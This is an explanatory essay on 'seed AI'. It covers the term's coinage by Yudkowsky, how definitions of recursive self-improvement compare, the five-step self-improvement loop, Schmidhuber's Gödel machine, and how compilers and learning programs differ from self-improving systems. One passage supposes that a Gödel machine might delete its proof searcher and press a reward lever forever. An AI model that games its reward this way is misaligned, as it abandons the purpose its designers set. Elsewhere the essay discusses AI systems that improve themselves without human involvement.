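# Seed AI: what the term means and how a self-improving system differs from an ordinary tool

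## What "seed AI" means and where the term came from

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence designed to understand and change its own workings so that each improvement can help it make the next. It may begin well below human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, coined the term in the late 1990s. The idea matters to AI safety because a program that keeps rewriting itself may eventually differ so much from the one people wrote that it is unclear whether it is still a tool.

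Nobody has yet built a seed AI in the full sense. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic wrote that no AI could yet design and develop its own successor unaided, but that one might come sooner than most institutions expect. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects vocabulary from 28 publications, starting in 1965, and their statement is among the latest.

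### The definition

The standard wording comes from the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length study of how to give an AI benevolent goals. The glossary defines a seed AI as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which appeared in print in 2007, uses the same wording except that "self-modification" replaces the first "self-improvement". Yudkowsky wrote both texts at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

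Self-modification is any change that a system makes to its own code, parameters or design, whether or not the change helps. Self-improvement is self-modification that makes the system better by a stated measure, called the criterion. Improvement becomes recursive when a change that the system keeps also makes it better at producing later improvements. A program that speeds up its own routine for sorting photographs has improved itself, but not recursively, because faster sorting doesn't help it make further improvements. If it instead becomes better at programming and uses that skill to improve itself further, the improvement is recursive. The improvement loop is the cycle of describing the system, proposing a change, judging it, installing it and starting again from the changed system. A successor is either the changed version or a new system that the old one designs to take over its work.

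The phrase "designed for" also matters. An earlier version of the wiki entry at LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, granted that any sufficiently intelligent being could work out how to improve itself recursively, but said a seed AI was different because its builders intended it to modify itself from the start. They would choose an architecture suited to rewriting, and the entry suggested that neural networks and evolutionary algorithms might be poorly suited to it.

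### A smaller first target

The attraction of the idea is that it changes what the builder has to achieve. The obvious way to get a machine as capable as a person is to write one. In *Levels of Organization* Yudkowsky proposed to begin instead with a set of crude subsystems that nonetheless work together, a "complete but imbecilic mind", and to let whatever intelligence it shows, however slight, go into the work of extending it. The LessWrong entry once drew the contrast with IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and with Cyc, a large hand-built store of everyday knowledge, both of which get better only when people edit them. (It also described both as attempts at an immediately human-equivalent mind, which is a generous description of a quiz player.)

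Yudkowsky denied that this was a shortcut. A seed AI does not bootstrap itself from an unintelligent core, he wrote, because the method yields nothing until there is some intelligence to use. Early on, the system would work on small parts of itself, using simple performance measures that its programmers supply. In a February 2002 mailing-list post, *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that about 80 per cent of the effort would go into general intelligence, 10 per cent into making that intelligence self-improving and 10 per cent into making it "Friendly", his word for reliably benevolent.

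The early plans were correspondingly modest. *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, the 2001 companion to *Creating Friendly AI*, supplied the theory of mind on which that work rests. In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) set two opening goals for the project: get the parts working in isolation, then get them to produce one "choreographed" thought together. The programmers would arrange in advance exactly how that thought would run, so the plan involved no spontaneous growth, at least at the beginning.

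However, one passage in *Creating Friendly AI* raises the possibility that a self-modifying system without general intelligence could set off an open-ended growth of complexity. Yudkowsky offered this as an assumption for safety planning, much as a bridge engineer assumes far more and far heavier traffic than anyone expects. He wrote that a cautious forecaster would instead assume that self-enhancement takes off only near human-equivalent intelligence.

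### Forerunners and coinage

The idea that a machine might grow into its abilities, or build something better than itself, is much older than the term "seed AI". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) name Alan Turing, John von Neumann and the statistician I. J. Good among the earlier writers who discussed where human-level AI might lead.

In 1950 Turing proposed a child machine, a program that would imitate a child's mind and then be educated, rather than one written to imitate an adult's. Von Neumann, working on the theory of machines that build machines, conjectured a threshold of complexity below which an automaton can construct only things simpler than itself, and above which it can reproduce or even construct something more complicated. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest person, and called it "the last invention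 that man need ever make". Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

A seed AI has something in common with each of these earlier ideas but differs from all of them. Good's machine starts above the human level, whereas a seed AI may start far below it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished seed AI from Turing's proposal in *Superintelligence* (2014). He took Turing's child machine to have a more or less fixed architecture that it fills with content as it learns, whereas a seed AI can also improve the architecture. Bostrom expected the early improvements to come largely from trial and error, new information and the programmers' help. He expected the system to engineer new algorithms for itself only later, once it understood its own workings well enough.

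The term "seed AI" was in use by 1998, though accounts often date it to around 2000. On 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, announced a half-finished treatise with the alternative title "The Art of Seed AIs". The treatise grew out of a disagreement with Max More, a philosopher of transhumanism, who was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that a drastic leap beyond it would follow at once. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, explained that he had tried to write down the properties of a seed AI that bore on More's objection and realised that they needed a page of their own.

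By the following year, the term had picked up other meanings. When a correspondent, Rob Harris, compared seed AI to the evolution of life, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, replied that he had invented the term, and that it meant an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. Harris answered that he had seen "seed AI" on a philosophy list about eight months earlier and had taken it for a fancy name for artificial life, the simulation of living processes in software. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: seed AI*, said that he had published the term before then, but that artificial-life researchers might have reinvented it with another meaning. Yudkowsky's meaning lasted, and in May 2000 Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, presented a new version of the treatise as a guide to building "a self-improving or 'seed' AI". A notice from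 the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, titled *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, included the same short definition about understanding and rewriting source code.

### The definitions compared

Later writers have kept the general idea but changed the conditions. LessWrong's current entry defines a seed AI as an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with broad rather than specialised ability, that improves itself by recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention. Others define related terms. In Cunningham's collection, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) describes a "self-improving AI" as a system that understands its own behaviour and can change itself to improve. Favaro and Clark (2026) reserve "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. Clark, writing alone in the same month,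 called that the "maximalist" version and also described a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and the speed-up compounds.

The table sets each wording against the glossary entry of 2001.

| Wording | What it adds | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Source code and architecture as the things to rewrite | Design for the purpose; the ability is enough |
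| Yudkowsky, 2002 paper | Self-modification as a condition in its own right | Plain self-improvement, though the recursive kind stays |
| Yudkowsky, 2002 post | General intelligence and benevolent goals | Any separate mention of self-understanding |
| LessWrong, current entry | General intelligence, source code, no human help | Self-understanding, in the defining sentence |
| Omohundro, 2007 | Understanding of behaviour in particular | Recursion |
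| Favaro and Clark, 2026 | Full autonomy; a successor | Self-understanding and change to the system itself |
| Clark, 2026, "prosaic" | A laboratory's productivity as the measure | Any single system that improves itself |

The condition that a seed AI improve itself without human help causes the most trouble. Taken strictly, the LessWrong wording excludes the early stage of a seed AI as Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe it, when programmers still supply the measures of success and many of the improvements, so it fits the mature system much better than the seed. Requiring benevolent goals is also awkward, because an AI that was very good at rewriting itself but had terrible goals would not count as a seed AI. The 2002 post reads more like a list of what a project ought to build than a definition, and neither the 2001 glossary nor the 2002 paper includes the benevolence condition. The paper's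 wording is the most useful because it leaves open how much help the system gets, what its goals are and how far it will improve.

The term "seed AI" has not caught on especially well. Yampolskiy (2015) used it in the title of *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, but wrote the abstract about "recursively self-improving software". In Cunningham's chart of who reused whose vocabulary, "recursive self-improvement" is one of a handful of terms that caught on, while "seed AI" appears only in brackets beside it. Cunningham credits "recursive self-improvement" to the 2007 printing of *Levels of Organization*, but it was already in the glossary in 2001.

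### What there is to rewrite

Source code is the text in which programmers write a program. In 1999 it was natural to assume that the source code was the whole system, and that an AI able to read and rewrite it could therefore inspect and change every part of itself. Present-day systems are usually built around a foundation model, a large trained model, such as a language model, that serves as the base for other software. Most of the model's ability lies in its parameters, the very many numbers that training has adjusted, rather than in instructions that someone wrote. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model that gives it prompts, memory, a working procedure and access to other programs.

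A system that rewrites its scaffold is therefore "rewriting its own source code", even though most of its ability may stay the same. Retraining its own model may change a system profoundly without changing any of its code. The broader sense of self-modification avoids this difficulty because it covers code, parameters and design.

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. A tool, in the everyday sense, is an instrument that a person uses for their own purposes. "Tool AI" is a narrower term for a proposed kind of AI that computes and displays options but leaves every action to a person. Yudkowsky used "tool-level AI" differently in the 2001 glossary, to mean a system still at a primitive stage of development. A system could have weak abilities without being obedient to a user, and vice versa.

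### System, process, outcome and speed

Discussions of seed AI often confuse four concepts. A seed AI is a system, and recursive self-improvement is a process that the system would carry out. An intelligence explosion is a possible outcome of that process, in which ability rises rapidly. The term "hard takeoff" describes speed, and Yudkowsky defined it as a passage from human-equivalent intelligence or less to something far beyond it within days or hours.

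Yudkowsky did expect the four to arrive together. In 1999 he called transhuman intelligence the whole point of a seed AI, and in 2001 he thought an extremely fast takeoff was most likely. But this was a forecast about seed AIs, not part of the definition, as his reply to More shows. He wrote that a seed AI would probably get stuck when it had to understand its own architecture. It might get stuck again for lack of computing power, and with an unlucky balance of intelligence, efficiency and hardware it could stay at the human level for years. He guessed that this would last ten years at most, though he had little to support the figure. It would still be a seed AI during that time, even without an intelligence explosion.

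AI improvement can also feed on itself without a seed AI. In Clark's prosaic version, people and models together make a laboratory more productive, the laboratory produces better models, and these raise its productivity again, but no model redesigns itself unaided. Muehlhauser and Salamon define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Their definition doesn't require one AI to have rewritten itself into the next, and "fairly rapidly" could mean much longer than a week.

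There is no agreed way to measure even the speed of a takeoff. Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff" describes how quickly a single mind develops. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay Cunningham also quotes, uses the growth of the world economy. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be unprecedented in economic history.

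## What a system needs in order to rewrite itself

A seed AI would have to complete all five steps of the improvement loop, from describing itself to restarting in its modified form, and each step can fail in a different way.

Suppose a program has a library of a million pieces of code, each under its own name, listed in the order they arrived. To find one, the program reads down the list until it reaches the right name, which takes about half a million comparisons on average. If the list were in alphabetical order, the program could look at the middle entry, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat, which would take about twenty comparisons. Sorting the list would take roughly 20 million comparisons, but the faster search would save that many after about forty lookups. The program also searches this library whenever it looks for ways to change itself, so the improvement is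 recursive in a very small way: a faster search routine would help the program find later improvements.

### The five steps

The loop begins by producing a description of the running system that the system can read and reason about. Here the description should include the text of the search routine, its purpose, and the other parts of the program that affect it. Source code supplies the text but often leaves out the purpose. A description fails when it is incomplete or out of date. For example, if it omits the separate routine that adds new entries to the end of the list, the program will have no reason to change that routine, and the list will stop being sorted as soon as a new entry is added.

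The system then uses the description and whatever it has learned about programming to produce a candidate. In the example, the candidate is a new search routine and code to sort the list. This step often produces nothing useful. Random edits almost always produce code that doesn't run, and more conservative methods may make each comparison slightly faster but still leave a routine that scans the whole list.

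Judgement means testing the candidate against the criterion, then accepting or rejecting it. With a bad criterion, the system may accept a bad change. If only speed counts, the best possible routine immediately answers "not found" to every query. A better criterion also checks the answers, but if every test uses a freshly sorted list, a faulty candidate will pass and then lose entries in real use. Rejecting a good change is also a mistake, but it is harder to notice because nothing breaks. Judgement gets harder as systems become more general. Yampolskiy points out that a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, so it can be unclear whether the new version is better.

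In the July 2026 preprint *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that, even in principle, no procedure can decide for every possible successor whether it is good enough to count as an improvement. They rely on Rice's theorem, a classic result about how little one program can determine about all others. A judge could still be right about this particular program, though. The proof also treats performance as depending only on the answers a program gives. Both search routines give the same answers, so the theorem doesn't cover the gain in speed.

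Installation applies an accepted change and leaves the changed system running. This is difficult when the system is changing the code that makes the changes, because a program that overwrites the instruction it is executing will probably crash. Zhang and colleagues describe a safe handover in which the system first stores the new code as inert data, then redirects control to it, and only then overwrites the old code. The library program could do the same with its search routine if it also sorts the list before the handover.

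The changed system then runs the next cycle, which should start from a fresh description. If the program keeps the old one, it may go on proposing improvements to a routine that no longer exists. Errors can also carry over. Wang's *Self-Improving Machines*, a student's course page at the University of British Columbia, quotes Yampolskiy's warning that errors too small to affect performance are hard to detect and may build up over generations until the damage is irreversible. For example, if the library program's fast new routine can't find recent entries, lookups may still seem to work, but every later search for improvements will draw on an incomplete library.

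The cycle may also stop producing improvements. Yampolskiy's example is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions and can make them faster. If it were applied to its own code, it might become 20 per cent faster the first time, 3 per cent faster the second, and no faster after a few more rounds. These figures are illustrative, but the pattern is plausible because the compiler has a fixed set of ways to speed up code and soon uses them up.

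### What a machine might do better than a programmer

Human programmers already carry out all five steps on other people's software. In Part III of *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky listed reasons a machine mind might eventually do the work better.

Some of the requirements concern the system's ability to describe itself. People can think about their own thoughts, but they can't observe their individual neurons, how they form a memory, or how they shift their attention. A machine could have much better access to its own workings, since computers can record exactly what they have executed and copy stored data without loss.

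Yudkowsky proposed giving the AI a sense specialised for code, much as vision is specialised for sight. People who look at a chair see a chair, without having to work it out from patches of colour. Programmers have no such sense for code, and he compared them to a painter who lacks a visual cortex and has to draw one pixel at a time. An AI with a code sense might therefore program better than people well before it matched their general intelligence.

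Speed is another advantage. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can execute billions of steps in sequence in that time. Yudkowsky expected that simple, routine thinking could run orders of magnitude faster in a machine, even if creative thinking could not. A machine could also put enormous effort into small improvements that a person would find too boring to attempt. It might turn its deliberate reasoning into automatic routines, as though a chess master could write a search program and plug it into his intuition.

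A machine can also add hardware. Yudkowsky estimated that prefrontal capacity grew about sixfold in the five million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. The computing power that a fixed budget could buy was then doubling every eighteen months, and at that rate it would grow sixfold in 3.9 years. He added that several AIs might share thoughts and skills directly, or that a project might put all its hardware into one large mind. He wrote that one person's advantage over six chimpanzees is much greater than six people's advantage over one person.

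These arguments concern advantages machines could have, and Yudkowsky granted that people had their own, including far more raw computing power than any machine of the time. The hardware argument is also weaker than it first appears because, as Yampolskiy notes, buying more memory makes almost any program perform better without making it better at improving itself. The improvement would count as recursive only if the system engineered a faster kind of memory.

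The argument from self-access has held up worst. It still applies to the scaffold around a language model, but Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed models can inspect and control their own parameters. The parameters are also orders of magnitude too large to fit in the context window, the text a model can take in at once. An AI company's staff can open the file that stores the parameters, but that doesn't show the model what they do.

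### From blind changes to understood ones

Yudkowsky did not expect a young seed AI to use these advantages well. He regarded evolution as the extreme case of design by trial and test, in which the individual steps involve no intelligence. Evolution can accumulate thousands of small gains, but it has great trouble making two changes that are helpful together if each is harmful alone.

The library program needs two changes that help only when made together. Searching by halves fails on an unsorted list, and keeping the list sorted takes time without helping the old search routine. A process that tried one change at a time would reject both, while a programmer who understood the purpose of the list would make both at once.

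Yudkowsky described four stages in an AI's understanding of its own code. At first it can transform code without altering the method, as an optimising compiler does, so the library program would read down the list a little faster. Next it grasps simple facts about what code is for, and could recognise that a sorted list and an unsorted one serve the same purpose. He thought in 2002 that even this was beyond existing AI, if the system had to work it out alone. (A present-day language model will suggest the faster search readily enough, though it has seen the method in countless textbooks.)

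At the third stage, the AI can connect a simple measure, such as how quickly it finds a useful entry, to the algorithm responsible, so it can invent and test new algorithms. At the fourth, it has a concept of intelligence as the product of the whole system. It can trace how a piece of code contributes to that product and can add something new. Yudkowsky cautioned that an AI able to invent algorithms won't necessarily invent good ones. In the early stages, the AI's work on itself would be useful mainly as a measure of the project's progress.

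The order of the stages makes sense, because it is hard to redesign something without knowing what it is for. But the scheme provides no mechanism for moving from one stage to the next, so it does not show that a system could do this on its own.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines*, a 2003 paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes an exact version of self-rewriting that leaves much less to judgement. The program can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. It is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves in 1931.

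The machine starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and may do so quite poorly. It also starts with a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites of the whole program, including the proof searcher itself.

The machine's description of itself takes the form of axioms, statements from which its proofs may start. They cover:

- how the hardware changes from one step to the next
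- the rewards available and the costs of computing and acting
- what the designers know about the environment
- the rules of probability, arithmetic and text manipulation
- the machine's initial state, including its original software
- the utility function, which states the goal

The program can also add observations of its current state, but reading a piece of storage may change its contents. For example, the counter that marks the current instruction changes while the program reads it. The machine therefore first checks whether a piece of storage will stay unchanged while the program reads it.

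A typical utility function is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env the state of its environment, r(t) the reward at the present time t, and T the end of the machine's life. E is the expected value given s and Env. It also takes into account the resources used for computing, including the search for proofs.

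Before it makes a rewrite, the machine must prove what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(state at t₁ with switch = 1) > u(state at t₁ with switch = 0)

The machine runs the proposed rewrite at time t₁ if the switch is set to 1, and keeps running its present software if the switch is left at 0. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because the machine needs a moment to check the result and act on it.

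For the library program, such a proof would have to account for the 20 million comparisons needed for sorting, the number of lookups still to come, and the routine that adds new entries. If the machine were likely to make only ten more lookups, the theorem would be false and the slow routine would stay. The machine only has to show which utility is greater, so it doesn't need to calculate either one exactly. In a similar example from Schmidhuber, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines is worth the negligible time the change takes.

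The proof searcher tries short programs that write proofs. These programs can add only axioms, recorded observations and steps that follow by the rules of logic, so they can't produce an invalid proof. The searcher gives each program time in proportion to a probability fixed in advance, and shorter programs generally get more.

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite made in this way is "globally optimal". The proof depends on what happens if the switch stays at 0. The present software would keep searching, so the value of leaving the switch at 0 includes any better rewrite it might find later. Suppose the searcher would soon discover a faster way to search the library. If the machine can still adopt that method after sorting the list, it loses nothing by sorting now. If sorting now would delay the better method by too much, the target theorem is false and the machine should wait. The same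 reasoning covers the effect of a rewrite on all later rewrites.

A rewrite is therefore "optimal" only in the narrow sense that switching now beats waiting, given this utility function, these axioms and this proof searcher. The new program may not be the best one possible, and the machine may not keep improving. If pressing the same lever forever brings the greatest reward, the machine may delete its proof searcher and press the lever, which would be the correct choice under its own criterion. The guarantee also depends on the axioms being true. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes only that they are consistent, but consistent axioms could still describe the hardware wrongly and so allow a harmful rewrite.

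One reason the proof requirement makes the machine impractical is that many good changes have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine can't adopt improvements that depend on them. Löb's theorem is a further obstacle when a system has to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much in such cases either. That is a fair answer if the human also insists on a proof, but programmers usually just test the new routine on some examples and keep the old one in case of trouble.

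The other reason, which is worse in practice, is how long the search can take. Schmidhuber shows that his searcher is as fast as any particular proof-writing program up to a constant factor, but that constant can be enormous. Take a language with 100 equally likely instructions and a proof-writing program that is twenty instructions long. The program gets one part in 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, of the search time. A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would take more than 20,000 times the age of the universe to run one step of it.

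Schmidhuber answers that the machine can rewrite its own searcher and escape the constant, but the original searcher has to find that first rewrite. He suggests giving the machine useful theorems as extra axioms, so that it needn't prove them from scratch, but doesn't say which ones to choose. Yampolskiy considers this whole family of methods computationally infeasible. After summarising a 2011 paper by Steunebrink and Schmidhuber on how to implement the machine, Wang asked why no working version existed. Later systems mostly do without proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, tests its rewrites on benchmarks instead.

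### How complete must the description be?

A system that modifies itself without proofs still needs a description of itself. Zhang and colleagues at Beijing Normal University and Swarma Research argue that a system must be able to describe itself completely before it can modify itself completely. They start from von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton, which carries a blueprint of itself, and look for something similar in self-improving AI. They propose introspection, by which they mean the ability to simulate one's own operation and use the result to direct changes, rather than conscious experience.

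A finite program can contain a complete description of itself without needing an endless series of descriptions inside descriptions. A *quine*, for example, is a program that prints its own text. It stores a template of itself as data, along with instructions to print the template with a copy of the template inserted in the right place. Kleene's second recursion theorem generalises this trick. For any mechanical procedure that turns programs into programs and always finishes, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version.

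Zhang and colleagues use this theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified successor. Without the limit, a simulation might never end.

Their main result about what a system needs concerns "complete directed self-modification", the ability of a system to write any content into any part of its own source, leave the rest unchanged, and still be able to do the same again. They argue that a finite system with this ability must contain a working body, a compact description of the whole body, and an interpreter that can expand the description.

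The theorem has two stated assumptions. The system must be self-contained, which means that nobody supplies it with its own code from outside. Its changes must also be directed, which means that the system computes them itself from the information available to it. The system may receive rewards from outside, because a reward can help select a change but doesn't supply the system with its own code.

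A system that can rewrite itself must be able to produce its entire source, because if it is asked to change nothing, its output must match that source. A finite text can't contain a complete literal copy of itself as a smaller part, so the system must store a description in some other form and expand it.

The first half of this argument also has to assume that a system modifies itself by writing out a complete successor, which is how Zhang and colleagues model it. A program that edits its own storage in place stays the same if it does nothing, and it can replace one line without being able to reproduce the others. The library program could replace its search routine this way using little more than a description of that routine.

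They also acknowledge two exceptions, one for each assumption. A system doesn't need an internal description if it can get its own code from its surroundings, or if its changes are blind, like random mutations. They place both kinds of system below the threshold, because the first depends on outside support and the second doesn't direct its own changes.

The first exception covers a great many programs. Ordinary programs can read their own source from a file, and a programmer would normally let the library program do that. Calling this a lack of autonomy seems strained, because the program could still choose, test and install its own changes. The second exception doesn't inevitably lead to decline. In Zhang and colleagues' own account of von Neumann's automaton, random mutations produce useful, heritable changes once there is reproduction and selection.

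The subtitle of Zhang and colleagues' preprint refers to "the critical threshold for recursive self-improvement", but their theorem doesn't establish that threshold. It concerns the ability to modify every part of a system, and recursive improvement may need much less. For example, a system could keep improving its search and programming routines without ever changing the code that opens its files. The companion theorem says that their kind of program can eventually turn itself into any other program, but it uses a judge that accepts every change, so the program can reach bad programs as well as good ones. Zhang and colleagues call the threshold a conjecture and say that their results don't guarantee improvement.

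Language models are further from being able to rewrite themselves. The preprint contains no new experiments, and its review of earlier ones finds only partial and unreliable self-knowledge in current models. A computer can copy a model's parameters exactly because it stores each one as a finite string of digits, although the preprint argues that a model's description of its own parameters can only be approximate because they are numerical and not symbolic. The harder problem is working out which digits to change, which an exact copy would not solve.

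## How fixed programs, learning programs and fragments differ from a seed AI

Almost every program changes something as it runs, if only the contents of its memory, so the mere presence of change doesn't make a program a seed AI. Three questions separate the cases better:

- What can the system change?
- Who supplies the criterion by which a change counts as an improvement?
- Does a change that the system keeps affect how it makes the next one?

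When a model learns from examples, each adjustment starts from the parameters left by the previous one, so every change affects the next in a trivial sense. A seed AI also has to get better at finding, judging or installing changes, and a model can go through many adjustments without getting better at any of these.

| System | What it can change | Who supplies the criterion | Does a kept change affect how it makes the next? |
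|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | The numbers in its memory | Nobody, since it doesn't judge changes | No |
| Chess engine | Its notes on positions during a game | The programmers, who decide how it scores a position | No |
| Model with a fixed learning algorithm | Its parameters | The people who choose the training objective | No, the algorithm stays the same |
| Optimising compiler, run on its own source | The machine code of its next copy | The programmers, who write the rules for faster code | The next copy takes less time to make but comes out the same |
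| Seed AI | Potentially any part, including those that find and judge changes | The programmers at first, later perhaps the system itself | Yes |

The calculator and the chess engine are fixed-function programs, which keep working as their authors wrote them no matter how often they run. A chess engine may beat every human player, but after a million games it will still choose its moves by the same method.

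A young seed AI would be far less impressive. In his 2001 milestones, Yudkowsky guessed that programmers could use hand-coded concepts to teach one noughts and crosses once it could string together simple thoughts. A system's ability is therefore a poor guide to what kind of system it is.

### A compiler that compiles itself

The compiler is the hardest entry in the table to classify because it can work on itself. It translates source code into machine code, the instructions that a processor executes. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can compile its own source code.

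Suppose a programmer first builds such a compiler with optimisation switched off. This copy, A, takes 100 seconds to compile the compiler's source. The source contains all the optimisation rules, and A follows them correctly if slowly, so the copy that it produces, B, is optimised. B compiles the same source in 80 seconds. One might hope that B's own product, C, would be faster again, but C is identical to B and also takes 80 seconds:

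A(source) = B, after 100 seconds

B(source) = C = B, after 80 seconds

A and B come from the same source, so they carry out the same translation. If the output depends only on the source and not, say, on the time of day, every further round will produce B again. B is a fixed point, a result that the procedure returns unchanged.

Every later build takes 20 seconds less, which is a real gain, but B optimises code no better than A did. The essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares a self-optimising compiler to buying a single bond and not reinvesting the interest.

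Yampolskiy's compiler, which still gains a little on its second pass, must work differently. A time limit could produce that second gain. Suppose the compiler searches for optimisations for one minute and then stops. B runs 1.25 times as fast as A, so it gets through a quarter more of the search in that minute and may find something A missed. C would then be slightly faster than B, and so on until the extra speed no longer leads to new optimisations. For a few rounds, each change this compiler keeps does affect how it makes the next, but hardly anyone would call it a seed AI.

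Real compilers keep improving because people keep changing their source code. *Compiler Quest*, an online programming tutorial, begins with a primitive compiler whose main merit is that it can build itself. The programmer adds a small improvement by hand and compiles the result. The slightly better language makes the next improvement easier to write, but the ideas still come from the programmer.

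Yampolskiy calls this arrangement, in which people and software improve the software together, "indirect" recursive improvement. In the "direct" kind, the system makes all the changes itself. He adds that the indirect kind isn't really self-improvement if the scientists themselves don't change. AI companies now do something similar on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark, reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That figure measures the quantity of code, which may have grown much faster than its usefulness.

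### Yampolskiy's three levels

Yampolskiy also sorts software by what its changes to itself achieve. At his lowest level, self-modifying software changes without getting better. Some programs scramble their own code so that outsiders can't work out what it does, and some computer viruses alter their appearance so that detection software won't recognise them. The disguise helps the virus, but later disguises need not be better than the first. Such programs may replace nearly all of their code while the underlying algorithm stays the same, so the number of rewritten lines is a nearly worthless measure of how close a program is to a seed AI.

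Self-improving software gets better by some measure. Yampolskiy's examples include genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions, score each with a "fitness function", and produce the next batch by combining and varying the best ones. He expects large gains early, while easy improvements remain, and then smaller and rarer ones. A genetic algorithm might tune a program's settings very well, but it is unlikely to turn the program's basic method into a fundamentally more capable one.

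Yampolskiy also discusses learning to learn at this level, for example when a system selects the learning algorithm that will work best on a given problem. The selection procedure usually stays fixed, and the chosen algorithm doesn't go on to improve it, so the process isn't recursive even though the system is improving the way it learns. Yampolskiy uses Yudkowsky's term "non-recursive optimization" for cases like this, in which one component optimises another.

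At the highest level, recursively self-improving software could repeatedly replace its algorithm with a completely different approach. Each version should be better than the original at optimising its successors. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example. Anthropic's "We are not there yet" of 2026 applies only to fully autonomous self-improvement. A system could meet Yampolskiy's description while needing people to run its tests or approve its changes.

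Yampolskiy sometimes sets a much stricter condition, writing that a truly recursive system would escape diminishing returns and make more substantial improvements over time. This is a poor condition for a definition. A system that redesigned itself ten times, with each redesign helping with the next, would have improved recursively even if the tenth gain was the smallest. His own paper allows for systems with a finite number of improvements, and treats a single fundamental improvement as the most trivial case. Growing returns are better treated as a prediction about some recursive systems, which may be wrong.

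### Why learning is not yet recursive

Learning programs are much harder to distinguish from a seed AI than calculators are, because they acquire abilities that nobody wrote into them. LessWrong's entry quotes the computer scientist Arthur Samuel, who in 1959 described machine learning as giving computers the ability to learn "without being explicitly programmed". According to the entry, such programs have got better at their tasks but have not come to understand or improve their own programming.

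When a model learns to read handwritten digits, the learning algorithm shows it an image in each round, compares its answer with the correct one, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a million rounds the model may read digits very well, but the algorithm still applies the same rule as in the first round, and skill at reading digits does not help to find a better rule.

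Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, made a similar point about people. Humans improve their ability to improve to a limited extent, because they learn and practise, and one discovery often makes another easier. But they have never rewritten the brain that makes the discoveries, which is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago.

The earlier *Levels of Organization* puts this more generally, dividing a process into an improver and the content it improves. In a "weakly self-improving" process, the improver stays roughly constant while the content grows, as when human brains add to a culture. A process is "strongly self-improving" if better content makes the improver itself more intelligent, and the paper puts seed AI in this class. By 2006 Yudkowsky preferred to say only that it should be possible to build some minds of this kind.

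Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*, doubted that the distinction was real. In a 2006 exchange with Yudkowsky, he argued that the top level of an intelligent system may have to be simple and may as well stay fixed. His example was a program in which many modules bid for the chance to act and an auctioneer picks the highest bid. The auctioneer contains almost no knowledge and never changes, yet the program can become very intelligent as its modules improve. Baum also argued that culture affects thought itself. For instance, people discovered the axiomatic method and passed it on, and it made them better at discovering other things.

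Yudkowsky answered that an AI could apply its whole intelligence to improving itself, whichever level contributed most. He contrasted this with people by inviting Baum to try, by thought alone, to make his neurons run at 200 megahertz instead of 200 hertz, or to give his mind a hundred times as much brain to run on. He admitted that the challenge was unfair but thought its point valid. He supposed that changes to the brain's "firmware", its built-in organisation, could bring equally large gains, and people can't make those changes either.

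The reply shows that people can't make some very large improvements. It doesn't show that a system with a fixed top level must soon run out of improvements, so it doesn't rule out Baum's auctioneer. A fixed component matters only if it limits the others. The digit reader's learning rule probably does, because the model learns everything through it, but an auctioneer that compares bids correctly may never limit the rest of the system. Yampolskiy leaves open whether a recursively self-improving system would need some code that never changes, such as its goals or the module that checks its successors. He compares such code to DNA that evolution has preserved across many species.

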